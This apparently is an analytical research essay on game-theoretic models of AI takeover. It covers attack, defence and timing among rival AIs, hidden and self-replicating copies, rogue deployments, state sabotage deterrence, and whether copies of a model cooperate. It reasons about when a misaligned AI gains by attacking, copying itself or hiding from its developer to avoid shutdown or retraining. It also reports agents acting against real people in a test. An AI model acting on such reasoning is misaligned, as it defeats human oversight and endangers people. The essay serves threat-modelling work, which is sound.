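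A penalty for failure changes this. If a failed attack is worth less than about 0.70 to each AI, instead of the 0.80 it gets from a successful defence, neither gains by abandoning mutual defence. For AIs with a *c* of 0.4, it would have to be worth less than about 0.09, nearly as bad as destruction. Keeping AIs uncertain of their position is therefore much more useful if failed attacks also carry a penalty.

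*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds a similar effect in a model of two states deciding whether to race to superintelligence. If they are sure that superintelligence is possible, the state that is behind may become desperate and the one that is ahead overconfident. Moderate uncertainty widens the range of conditions in which both would rather pause. This is only indirect support, because the states are uncertain about whether anyone can win, not about who is ahead. The paper also finds that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when winning brings a smaller advantage, much as a higher *c* discourages attacks here.

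Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend keeping AIs uncertain about both their position and their rivals' abilities. They acknowledge that this may seem backwards, since political scientists often argue that better information prevents wars. It does so by helping the two sides agree on a bargain that reflects their strength, but the model excludes bargaining. If AIs can bargain, secrecy could make conflict more likely.

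The same reader asked why a developer careless enough to build a dangerous AI would adopt any of these safeguards. That is a serious problem for a proposal such as designing AIs to want less, but less so for positional uncertainty, because a developer can make other companies' AIs less sure of their position just by hiding how capable its own models are.

### More rivals

An AI that wants to be alone must beat every rival, so each additional rival makes victory harder. If its chance against each is 63% and the contests are independent, its chance of beating them all is 40% with two rivals, 25% with three and 10% with five. The attack would probably also take longer, because the AI must divide its resources. If a second rival lengthened the attack from 30 to 40 days, the chance against each would fall to 37% and the chance of beating both to 14%.

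More rivals also make it harder for an AI to be confident that it is first. An AI that knows nothing about its rank among four has a 25% chance of being first. This is below the 28% that even the more ambitious AI needed in the earlier example, where it had only one rival to beat.

The multiplication above overstates safety if the rivals are copies of one model. Copies are likely to have the same weaknesses, so a method that disables one may disable them all, and an attacker with a 63% chance against one copy could have nearly the same chance against a hundred. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend a more varied population of AIs, so that an attacker would have to prepare different attacks, but they warn that one alignment method might not work on all of them.

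### Does the length of takeoff matter?

In the simple model, takeoff time cancels out, so a ten-year takeoff leads to the same outcome as a ten-day one if the attack, defence and lag times are the same. This is surprising because people debating AI takeover often assume that a slow takeoff favours a world with several powers.

The result assumes that both AIs' takeoffs are equally long. Suppose the second AI gets through takeoff 10% faster, perhaps by using published research. With an attack time of 30 days, a defence time of 20 and an initial lag of 15, the first AI wins only if its takeoff lasts less than 50 days, because in a longer one the second AI gains more than the 5 days the first had to spare. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that alignment might make a system slightly less capable. If it also made the second AI's takeoff 10% longer, the first AI's lead would grow with the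 length of the takeoff.

It also depends on an attack always working against a rival that has not completed its defence and never working against one that has. Bostrom had argued that the shape of a takeoff matters. In his example, a project takes nine months to go from human-level AI to an AI that does most of the work of improving itself, and then only three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead therefore reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival's AI does most of its own improvement. In the simple model, this large difference in ability has no effect, because only timing matters.

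Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that the shape of takeoff could matter if outcomes were uncertain. One rule they suggest makes the leader's chance of winning depend on the ratio of the two sides' resources. In its simplest form,

chance that the leader wins = leader's strength / (leader's strength + laggard's strength)

If both AIs double in strength every year, a three-month lead makes the leader 1.19 times as strong as its rival and gives it a 54% chance. If they double every month, the same lead makes the leader eight times as strong and gives it an 89% chance. The claim that takeoff length is irrelevant therefore seems to result from the model's simplifications.

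Under this rule, a lead can also fade. If strength grows by the same amount each day, an AI that is 50 days ahead has a 67% chance on day 100 but only 51% on day 1,000. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein write that the leader's chance should stay constant or rise as long as capability grows at least linearly. This holds if the outcome depends on the difference in strength, but not if it depends on the ratio. Economists also ask whether early leads last. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) sets out a framework for distinguishing between temporary gains from an early lead in AI and self-reinforcing advantages.

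People can also prepare during a takeoff, without waiting for a second AI. Suppose they begin a 400-day programme of defences when the first AI's takeoff begins, and its attack takes 30 days. The AI can finish its attack before the defences are ready only if takeoff lasts less than 370 days. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that a takeoff over months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond to an American lead, though an unexpected jump in capabilities could still take it by surprise. IAPS also doubts that even an early superintelligence could easily overcome nuclear deterrence, since states can isolate the systems that control their weapons from outside networks.

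### One choice, one perfect defence and no people

The model gives each AI only one choice. If a second round let the laggard strike back after a failed attack, the leader could still complete a defence first, provided the times stayed the same and each AI did one thing at a time. Suppose the laggard is 5 days behind. The leader's attack fails on day 30, and it can complete a defence by day 50. The laggard finishes its own defence on day 25 and can't finish an attack until day 55. The gap between the leader's defence and the laggard's attack always equals the original lead. Retaliation would be a greater danger if the laggard could prepare an attack and a defence together, or if several rivals divided the work.

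The model also assumes that a completed defence permanently stops every attack, from any source. This fits a fixed software flaw better than a takeover with many possible methods. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto and SammyDMartin, 2025) proposes separate defences for cybersecurity, biosecurity and physical infrastructure. If an AI can protect its software in 20 days but needs 200 to protect the power stations it relies on, its real defence time is 200 days, while the attacker can choose whichever method is quickest. AI Futures Project reaches a similar conclusion from a scenario of competing AIs, in which a misaligned AI concentrates on any important area where causing harm is easier than preventing it. Both arguments suggest that the first AI would need a shorter lead than the software example implies, and perhaps none.

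The reader who raised the question of equilibria also expected more realistic models to favour the leader. A leader could use its extra information and resources in many ways other than a single attack or defence. For example, it might buy up chips or slow down a rival's research to increase its lead before any fighting began.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that AIs cannot bargain. They defend this by citing two conditions under which the political scientist James Fearon thought rational parties might fight: private information and an inability to commit to a deal. The same reader objected that AIs might be able to make agreements they could not break. If so, even a leader that was sure to win might prefer a deal to the losses of a war.

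Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model leaves out people. They think it suits attacks between AIs, which might resemble cyberattacks, better than an attempt to disempower humanity, which would probably look more like a conventional war. People also have no takeoff or lag time in the relevant sense. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* later used a bargaining model for conflict between AI and humanity. Leaving people out probably makes attacks look too attractive, because an AI that failed to destroy a rival would also have shown people that it was dangerous, and they might shut it down.

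### Why the timing model gives different advice

Having more rivals seems to give an AI a reason to strike sooner in titotal's model, but a reason not to strike at all in the Lag-Attack-Defence model.

Separating the number of rivals from the rate at which they arrive resolves part of the disagreement. In the timing model, having ten times as many contenders at every date makes the AI's chance ten times smaller but doesn't change the best date to strike. That date moves earlier only if the number of contenders grows faster. The Lag-Attack-Defence model has a fixed number of AIs and no option to wait, so it can't capture an AI's concern about rivals that don't exist yet.

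The models also differ in what an AI can do besides attack. An AI in titotal's model can't make itself safe and expects its enemies to destroy it eventually, so it chooses only when to attack. In the Lag-Attack-Defence model, an AI can build a defence and survive. If titotal's AI had a peaceful alternative too, its best strategy would be much the same as in the Lag-Attack-Defence model. In the earlier illustration, an AI's chance of final success peaked at 6.8%, so it would plan an attack if peaceful compliance was worth 5% of a complete victory. With twice as many contenders at every date, its chance would peak at 3.4% and it would never attack.

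As *c* approaches zero in the Lag-Attack-Defence model, so does the confidence in its lead that an AI needs before attacking. An AI that expects nothing from coexistence should therefore attack even if it is probably behind, as titotal's kamikaze AI does.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how the lack of a defence affects the people and states racing to build AGI, or artificial general intelligence. In its model, whoever comes second gets almost none of the prize and still suffers if the winner's AI turns out to be misaligned. The advantage of moving first is then

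(own chance of alignment × prize) − cost + damage × (own chance of alignment − rival's chance)

Suppose the prize is worth 100, building the AI costs 20, and a misaligned AI would do damage of 200. If a competitor thinks it and its rival each have a 70% chance of aligning their AI, it is better off by 50 if it moves first than if its rival does. If it gives its rival only a 50% chance, the difference is 90. Distrust of a rival therefore encourages haste when moving first is the only way to be safe from that rival.

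The two models also differ in whom an AI has to defeat. In titotal's basic version it has to defeat humanity, and additional AIs don't make that harder. In the Lag-Attack-Defence model it has to defeat its rivals, so each one is another obstacle.

An AI could be discouraged from attacking by existing rivals that can defend themselves, while the prospect of more rivals may prompt it to attack. Suppose an AI knows it is first and values a successful attack at 1, coexistence at 0.5 and a failed attack at 0.2. It should then attack if its chance of success is above 37.5%. Against one rival, its chance is 63%. A second equally strong rival would reduce this to 40%, and a third to 25%, which is too low to justify an attack. If the AI expects the second and third rivals to arrive within a few months, it has a reason to attack now that it would not have if it expected to face only one rival, or if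 the others had already arrived.

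## What changes when rivals are hidden or spread over many machines?

The Lag-Attack-Defence model assumes that an AI knows which rivals it faces and can attack any of them. In practice, some rivals might run where the AI can't see them, and a rival with many copies could survive an attack that destroyed most of them.

An AI could lack three different pieces of information about its rivals:

- Whether a rival exists. An AI that sees no rivals might defeat humanity and then lose everything to one that had stayed out of sight.
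- Where a rival runs. An AI that knows about a rival but can't locate it can still build a defence or offer a deal, but it has nothing to aim at.
- How many copies a rival has. An AI that has destroyed every copy it knows about can't tell whether it has won.

None of these is the same as positional uncertainty, where an AI knows about its rival but not which of them is ahead.

Suppose an AI would beat humanity 60% of the time. It thinks there is a 30% chance of a hidden rival, which would have a 50% chance of winning the war that followed. The AI's chance of final success is 0.6 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.5), or 51%. If it first searches with a method that would detect a rival 80% of the time, and finds nothing, the chance that a rival exists falls to about 8% and the AI's chance of success rises to about 58%. But searching takes time and might reveal the AI.

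### Where could a hidden AI run?

An AI could run without permission inside its developer's own data centres, which have the best hardware and already hold its weights. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) calls this a rogue deployment, meaning "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". METR, a research group that tests models for dangerous abilities, had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. METR expected this to change substantially within months, so the finding is already dated. The companies also took part voluntarily, and any of them could have withdrawn without METR announcing it.

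A hidden AI running outside its developer's systems would have to rent or steal computing power. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes security experts who think model size is the main obstacle. The strongest models take up hundreds of gigabytes, and moving that much data across a monitored network would probably attract attention.

Monitoring of this kind has caught agents before. The *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes a July 2026 hacking test during which the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken unsanctioned action on the internet against real people and organisations. The institute contained the activity within about an hour of noticing it, but an AI that drew less attention might go unnoticed for much longer.

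Rented machines also cost money. At the price customers pay for Claude Fable 5.2, running 100 copies nonstop would cost nearly $32 million a year. Copies that stay in contact can share their work, but people and rivals could also notice their messages.

A hidden AI also goes out of date. Its weights stay the same unless it has enough computing power to train further, while developers keep releasing better models. It could switch to newer open weights. AISI found that two recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. But after switching, the machines would be running a different model, perhaps with different goals.

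A secret state project would have the fewest of these problems, because a government can supply chips, electricity and money. Other states and their AIs might not know the project exists.

### How well can AIs copy themselves?

A hidden AI is much harder to remove if it can copy itself without help. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines rogue replication as one or more agents learning to copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown. The resulting population keeps running without authorisation.

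METR earlier described a threat model called Autonomous Replication and Adaptation. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) compares it with similar threat models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and lists the main abilities involved as resource acquisition, self-replication and self-improvement. In METR's later rogue replication threat model, agents escape their developer's control, earn money, buy more computing power and grow into a large population that resists shutdown.

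Some tests measure the necessary skills separately. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results from RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations with tasks such as buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of the evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing a copy on a new machine and keeping access to it.

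A real AI would have to do all of this in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance of succeeding at each of four stages, it would have about a 13% chance of completing all four. AISI also simplified the tasks, and judged that the models it tested were unlikely to succeed in the real world.

In May 2026, the research organisation Palisade tested longer sequences, in which a model had to break into another computer and set up a working copy of itself there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports more than 1,000 experiments. Open-weight models gained full control of the target in 64% of runs, excluding those where the model refused. The agent responsible for the copying then found the model files it needed in only 26%. In a harder version, the new copy had to start the next round itself. One model produced a working copy in 2 of 32 runs and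 another in 1 of 16, about 6% each.

Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, thinks AI is quickly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue system. The security expert Jamieson O'Reilly replied that the test computers were "like soft jelly", and that a company with even moderate monitoring would be a harder target (Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes both). The success rates would probably be lower against real companies, but his objection doesn't change the trend that newer models are better at hacking.

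The need for hardware made copying harder in a test from June. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes 32 trials in which an AI agent already had full access to a suitable machine. The agent launched a copy of itself in 93.8% of them when the copy didn't have to run its own model, but in only 68.8% when it did. Copies that rely on a model running elsewhere are also easier to stop, because someone may be able to switch that model off.

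Small models need less hardware. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes two experiments that Anthropic published in October. In one, 15 television boxes costing about $55 each jointly ran a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, though slowly. In the other, researchers planted a self-copying program on one of eight cloud computers and told it to install a working model on the rest. Only GLM-5.2, a larger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could complete every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials.

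Smaller models managed individual steps but not the whole sequence. Anthropic expects a smaller model to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and warned that such a program "would be challenging to shut down", according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers' software launched the models, the models were instructed to spread, and the target machines required no login. The experiment therefore shows that a model can spread through unprotected machines when asked to, but not whether one would try without being asked.

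Anthropic expects the number of infected devices to double every few days. If it doubled every three days and nobody removed any, one device would become about 1,000 in a month and about a million in two. If each copy needed 15 devices, a million devices would run about 67,000 slow copies of a fairly weak model. They would be a serious nuisance and hard to eliminate, but probably no match for an AI running in a modern data centre.

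### Would a hidden population grow?

A population of copies grows only if it gains copies faster than it loses them. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model this with an equation from ecology:

change in population per period = *N* × (κ × *p* − μ)

*N* copies jointly try to add more copies, and they succeed with probability *p*. If they succeed, they add κ*N* copies. Over the same period, shutdowns, expired accounts and other losses remove μ*N* copies. The population grows when *p* is greater than μ/κ.

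If copies work separately, their chance of success, *p*, doesn't depend on the number of copies, *N*. If they share discoveries, *p* rises with *N*. Suppose a population loses 10% of its copies in each period, and a success increases it by half. It then breaks even when *p* is 20%. If 16 copies succeed 10% of the time, and each doubling of the population makes failure about 2.4% less likely, *p* reaches 20% at about 463 copies. A smaller population dies out, while a larger one grows even if the model itself doesn't improve.

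A developer could therefore test 16 copies, watch them fail and wrongly conclude that 1,000 would fail too. Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published data on cyber tasks only cover groups of up to 16. They recommend increasing the number of agents gradually in controlled tests and measuring how their abilities change. Their figures are illustrative, and they don't claim that any current population is near the threshold.

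Encouragingly, the model also implies that an attacker might not need to destroy every copy. If a population of 1,000 lost 60% of its copies at once, the remaining 400 would fall below the 463 needed to sustain the population. Small increases in routine losses would help too. If the population lost 12% of its copies each period instead of 10%, that threshold would rise to about 2,000.

Hiding would make growth harder for the copies. If 1,000 copies split into ten groups of 100 that never communicated, an attacker who found one group would learn little about the others, but each group would be below the threshold. Staying in contact would solve that problem but make it easier for an attacker who found one group to find the rest. The model assumes that the copies never run out of machines and that large groups are no easier to detect than small ones. Both assumptions probably lead it to overstate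 how fast a large population would grow.

### What must an attacker destroy?

If a single surviving copy can rebuild on its own or retaliate, the attacker has to disable every copy. Suppose the copies run at 20 sites, and the attacker finds and disables each site independently with probability 0.9. On average only two sites survive, but the probability of disabling all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12.

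| Number of sites | Chance of reaching all, at 0.9 each | Chance of reaching all, at 0.99 each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% |

These figures hold only if finding one site doesn't help with finding another and the copies share no weakness. If there were a 50% chance that one flaw would disable every copy, the chance of a complete strike on 20 sites would rise from 12% to 56%. Spreading identical copies over many machines protects them against the loss of a machine, but much less against an attack on the model.

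In nuclear strategy, a second-strike force is one that can survive an attack and hit back. Submarines are the standard example, because an enemy that destroyed every missile on land would still face those at sea. The damage that the surviving missiles could do deters the enemy from attacking. An AI with many hidden copies might deter a first strike in the same way.

Suppose, as in the earlier example with three rivals, that an AI should attack only if its chance of success is above 37.5%. If it has a 90% chance of reaching each site, a rival with nine sites is worth attacking, because the chance of reaching them all is 39%. With ten sites, that chance falls to 35%, which is too low to justify an attack.

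But this works only if a single surviving copy is dangerous. Suppose the rival needs at least five of its 20 sites to retaliate. The attacker then succeeds whenever four or fewer survive, about 96% of the time. Similarly, an AI that survives only as a stored file can do nothing until someone gives it a machine to run on.

Hidden copies may be able to retaliate even if they are too weak to win a war. They would probably run on poor hardware and fall behind newer models, so there is good reason to doubt that they could win one. But a surviving copy could still tell people which AI had attacked it and how, and leave them to shut the attacker down. Doing so would expose it, though a copy that had already lost the rest of its population might have little reason to keep hiding.

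### When does secrecy prevent an attack, and when does it provoke one?

A second strike deters only a rival that knows about it. Suppose an AI has 20 hidden sites, but its rival thinks one site and 20 sites are equally likely. The rival puts its chance of success at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.12, or 51%. That is above the 37.5% threshold for attacking, so it attacks, although it would have held back if it had known there were 20 sites. The hidden AI would do best to prove that it has many copies without revealing where they are, which may be difficult.

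Secrecy can also make an AI attack out of fear. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may worry that the other will shoot. Each then has a reason to shoot first, and knows that the other does too.

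Two AIs that both prefer peace could still end up at war if each fears that the other will attack first. Suppose that peace is worth 0.8 to each, striking first is worth 0.6, and suffering a surprise attack is worth nothing. If an AI thinks that its rival will attack with probability *q*, waiting is worth 0.8 × (1 − *q*), which is less than 0.6 once *q* passes 25%. An AI that suspects its rival's estimate has passed 25% should raise its own, so moderate suspicion on each side can grow until one of them attacks.

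Dispersal reduces this danger. If enough of an AI's copies would survive to make a surprise attack worth 0.4 to it instead of nothing, it should strike first only when *q* is above 50%. If its rival's copies would survive as well, striking first might be worth only 0.3. Waiting would then be better even if an attack were certain. (The calculation simplifies by giving a first strike the same value whether or not the rival is also preparing one.)

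The most dangerous time may be while an AI is still dispersing. A rival that could reach each site with probability 0.9 has a 59% chance of reaching all of them if there are five, and a 12% chance if there are 20. If the rival sees the number of sites rising, it has a reason to attack before its chance falls below 37.5%. It may also be unable to tell whether the new copies are meant for retaliation or for an attack. An AI that is open about its strength could therefore provoke an attack while it is dispersing, even if the same openness would help prevent one afterward.

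### Why might the first AI disperse its own copies?

The first AI able to attempt a takeover has reasons to spread copies of itself even if no rival threatens it. A developer that controls every copy can shut down or retrain all of them, but a copy outside the developer's control could preserve the AI's original goals. Copies in several places would also protect the AI against a rival's first strike.

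Every extra copy raises the risk of discovery for an AI that is hiding its intentions. If people had an independent 5% chance of noticing each of 20 hidden copies in a given month, they would have a 64% chance of noticing at least one. They would be very unlikely to find all 20, so the AI would probably survive in some form, but its developer would know that it was dangerous. An AI that expects to grow much stronger while under its developer's control may therefore prefer not to make hidden copies. Dispersal makes more sense for an AI that expects its developer to replace it soon, or that fears a rival more than it fears people.

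Dispersed copies might not stay loyal to the original, either. Running a model doesn't change its weights, but copies can still become different in several ways:

- They build up different memories. In Anthropic's October experiments, small models left notes for later copies, and the success rate on the task of setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% later, Nolan reports. What a copy can do therefore depends partly on what it inherits.
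- They may train further, or replace their weights with those of a newer model.
- Some kinds of copy will spread more than others. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that copies which are better at evading detection, earning money or resisting interference will displace the rest. This process favours copies that are good at surviving, whatever the first AI wanted them to do.

Suppose each hidden copy has a 2% chance per month of turning against the original. After a year, about 22% will have done so, or about four out of 20. The first AI would then have created four new rivals, each of which knew a good deal about its plans. Shulman's superorganisms would prevent this by regularly returning members to a saved state, but an AI that has lost contact with its copies can't do that.

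Even loyal copies could expose one another if they couldn't communicate. Each would have to guess when the others planned to act, and one that acted too early would warn people about all of them. If the AI's goal was indexical, meaning that it referred to the AI itself, as in "keep me running", its copies might be rivals from the start. An AI with an impersonal goal has more to gain from spreading copies of itself, as long as it trusts them to keep that goal.

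### Can states deter a rival's AI project by threatening sabotage?

States may also want to attack an AI before it becomes too strong. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, if one state bids for dominance through AI, others will disable the project before it succeeds. They have reason to do so because the state may use the AI to dominate them, or it may fail to control the AI, which may then endanger everyone.

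The threatened measures start with spying and covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data. They escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, then physical attacks, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough for this kind of deterrence to exist already.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is compared to nuclear deterrence, but hiding weakens it. Hidden missiles strengthen nuclear deterrence because a state can still use them to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, rivals threaten to stop a project before it finishes, which they can't do if they can't find it. Suppose a state values dominance at 1, the present situation at 0.5 and a sabotaged project at 0.3. Ignoring the risk of losing control of the AI, the state should go ahead unless its rivals would find and disable the project at least 71% of the time.

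Hendrycks and colleagues reply that hiding a large project is impractical. Satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres. Burying one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars. Spies or hackers might still get in, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction or threaten something else the state values.

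This is convincing for a training run that needs an enormous data centre, but less so if developers learn to train strong models with fewer chips, or with chips spread over ordinary sites. Satellites also can't show what the computers inside a building are doing. To check that, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections by AI systems that would examine a project's code and report only whether it was building a dangerous model. States would have to trust the inspecting AI and agree on what counts as dangerous while abilities improve gradually.

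Sabotage may also be easier during training than afterwards. If a training run needs 20 sites working together, attackers may have to disable only one. Even if they have only an independent 10% chance of finding each site, they have an 88% chance of finding at least one. After training, each site may be able to hold a complete copy of the model, in which case the attackers would have to disable all 20.

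States also might not carry out the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided not to, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A government might show the same restraint if attacking a data centre could start a war with a nuclear power. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that cyberattacks should usually make physical attacks unnecessary. They recommend that states improve their cyberattacks, agree on how each side would escalate, and build data centres far from cities.

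But covert cyberattacks may be a poor deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs often go wrong by themselves, which would help to disguise sabotage. A state that mistook sabotage for bad luck would try again. It might also blame an innocent rival for an ordinary failure and retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues propose making each side's readiness to sabotage common knowledge, which would help states recognize sabotage but could make them more likely to see it where there was none.

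False rumours could be dangerous as well. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other's retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar understandings against fortifying data centres, because even a rumour of it could cause alarm. They also worry that advanced AI could find nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would remove the ability to retaliate that now makes a nuclear attack too risky. A state that believed its rival had a secret project of this kind would have Schelling's reason to attack first, even if the project didn't exist.

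MAIM works best against states that still control their AI and keep it in a few large data centres. A misaligned AI that expected other states to sabotage its project would have one more reason to copy itself elsewhere first. An attack on the data centre might then destroy the hardware without eliminating the AI.

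## Can AIs that share code trust each other more than strangers can?

Two AIs that each hope to take over might both do better by waiting than by attacking immediately. titotal gives an example in which each pair of numbers can stand for the two AIs' percentage chances of final victory, with the first AI's chance listed first.

| | Second AI attacks | Second AI waits |
|---|---|---|
| **First AI attacks** | 20, 20 | 51, 10 |
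| **First AI waits** | 10, 51 | 50, 50 |

If both AIs wait, they become strong enough to be sure of defeating humanity, and each then has an even chance of winning the war between them. If both attack, there is only a 40% chance that either wins. The AIs therefore do best as a pair if both wait, which is also the worst outcome for humanity.

But each AI does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the second AI waits, the first gets 51 by attacking and 50 by waiting. If the second attacks, the first gets 20 by attacking and 10 by waiting. The same is true for the second AI, so both attack and get 20 each, though they would get 50 each if both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, with waiting as cooperation and attacking as defection.

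An AI gains only one point by betraying a peaceful partner, so a small penalty would remove the temptation. People often rely on a third party to punish cheats, but titotal points out that the only third party strong enough here would be another AI, which would want to destroy both of them. Even a two-point penalty would only make waiting the best reply to waiting. Attacking would still be the best reply to attacking (18 points against 10), so each AI would need some reason to trust the other, which shared code might provide.

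### Can an AI treat its own choice as evidence?

Suppose the second AI makes the same choice as the first with probability *p*, and the first treats its own choice as evidence of the other's. Its expected payoffs are

waiting: 50*p* + 10(1 − *p*)

attacking: 20*p* + 51(1 − *p*)

Waiting is better when *p* is above 41/71, or about 0.58. If *p* is 0.9, waiting is worth 46 and attacking only about 23.

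*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano et al., 2014) traces the idea to Anatol Rapoport, who argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should be able to cooperate. J. V. Howard later compared such players to two good students who get the same answer to the same arithmetic problem. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality".

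This reasoning fits evidential decision theory, which recommends the action with the best expected outcome once the agent counts the action itself as evidence. Causal decision theorists reject it because they think an agent should consider only what its action would cause, and one AI's choice does not cause the other's. Umbrellas on the street are good evidence of rain, but leaving an umbrella at home won't keep the rain away. Similarly, an AI's decision to wait is evidence that its rival will wait too, but doesn't cause the rival to wait. Attacking still scores higher than waiting, by 1 point or 10 depending on what the rival has chosen.

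This objection is harder to accept when the two AIs are exact copies with the same input and no source of randomness. They can't choose differently, so neither can get 51 or 10. Functional decision theory, a third view, treats such copies as jointly deciding what their shared computation will do. A causal decision theorist can still reply that, given the other's choice, each copy would have got more by attacking. Philosophers have not resolved this dispute, and an AI's behaviour could depend on which side it takes. Two copies that follow causal decision theory will both attack. Something similar may have happened to Anthropic's copies, which all defected when they played a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

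Two AIs can also have a record of making the same choices even though neither's choice reveals anything about the other's. Suppose each AI waits 95% of the time, independently of the other. Their choices match about 90% of the time, well above the threshold of 58%. But an AI that decides to attack still faces a rival that waits 95% of the time, so attacking is worth 49.45 and waiting is worth 48. The value of *p* therefore has to measure how much one AI's choice reveals about the other's, rather than how often their choices match.

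### How do language models treat their copies?

Some language models cooperate more when told the other agent is similar to them. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a one-round prisoner's dilemma along with a score for how similar the other player was. Without any mention of similarity, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. As the score rose from 0% to 100%, six of the nine went from always defecting to always cooperating, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%.

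The other three models behaved very differently from one another. GPT-5.4 mini defected even when the score was 100%. It often reasoned, as a causal decision theorist would, that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often, 70% of the time, when the score was 80%, and then less and less until it always defected. GPT-4o chose more or less at random.

In their written reasoning, the models mostly tried to maximize their own payoff and expected a similar player to choose as they did. They usually assumed that a player who did not match them would defect. In titotal's table, that assumption lowers the chance of a match needed to justify waiting. An attacker then gets 20 whether or not the other player matches, so waiting is better once the chance of a match exceeds 25%.

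The models were also easy to fool. Kundu and colleagues told them that some scores came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which reveal nothing about how anyone will behave. Of the five models tested, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly recognized these scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. A rival could easily exploit an AI this trusting by faking a high score.

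In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested copies more directly. They told 13 models only that the other players were running the same model, and let them play one round without communicating. They scored results from 0, the worst equilibrium in which all players behave alike (mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma), to 1, the best joint result. Most of the smaller open-weight models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the prisoner's dilemma, so knowing that they faced a copy did not reliably lead them to cooperate.

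The two strongest models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored above 0 in nearly all two-player games. Several smaller models did well when both players had to make the same choice but scored below −0.5 when they had to make different ones. In games between teams of two or three, which the two strongest models did not play, most models did worse than the equilibrium once each player had three options. Identical AIs might therefore find it easier to all refrain from attacking than to divide up the work of an attack.

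A model's beliefs about its opponent can also affect how it cooperates over repeated rounds. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four models play a repeated game about contributing to a common fund. Telling a model that it was playing against itself, rather than "another AI agent", significantly changed how willing it was to cooperate.

### Programs that cooperate only with exact copies

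The dispute about evidence disappears if each AI can read the other's program before acting. Each AI could hand its decision to a program that reads the other AI's program before choosing. An AI's choice of program would then causally affect what the other program does, so a causal decision theorist would have no reason to object.

The simplest cooperative program waits if the other program's text is identical to its own and attacks otherwise. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. Preston McAfee and Howard described it in the 1980s, and Moshe Tennenholtz later used it to introduce program equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own program.

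Two CliqueBots form such an equilibrium in titotal's game. Both wait, so each gets 50. If one AI submits any other program, its rival's CliqueBot attacks, and that AI gets at most 20. CliqueBot also never waits when the other program attacks.

Its weakness is that it compares the programs' text, not their behavior. If a programmer adds a space or renames a variable, the original and the edited copy still behave identically towards everyone else, but they now attack each other as they would strangers. Two developers who independently had the same idea would almost certainly write it differently. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques. A list of approved programs would help a little, but someone would have to decide in advance which ones to trust.

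### Programs that look for a proof

A better program would base its choice on what its rival will do. Barasz and colleagues describe FairBot, which waits if it can prove that its rival will wait, and otherwise attacks. It looks for this proof using Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. These axioms also work for reasoning about programs, because programs and proofs can be represented as numbers. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never waits when its rival attacks.

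Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. This is harder to see, because each seems to need a proof about the other, which needs a proof about the first, and so on without end. The argument relies on a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955: if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" about some statement, then it can prove the statement itself.

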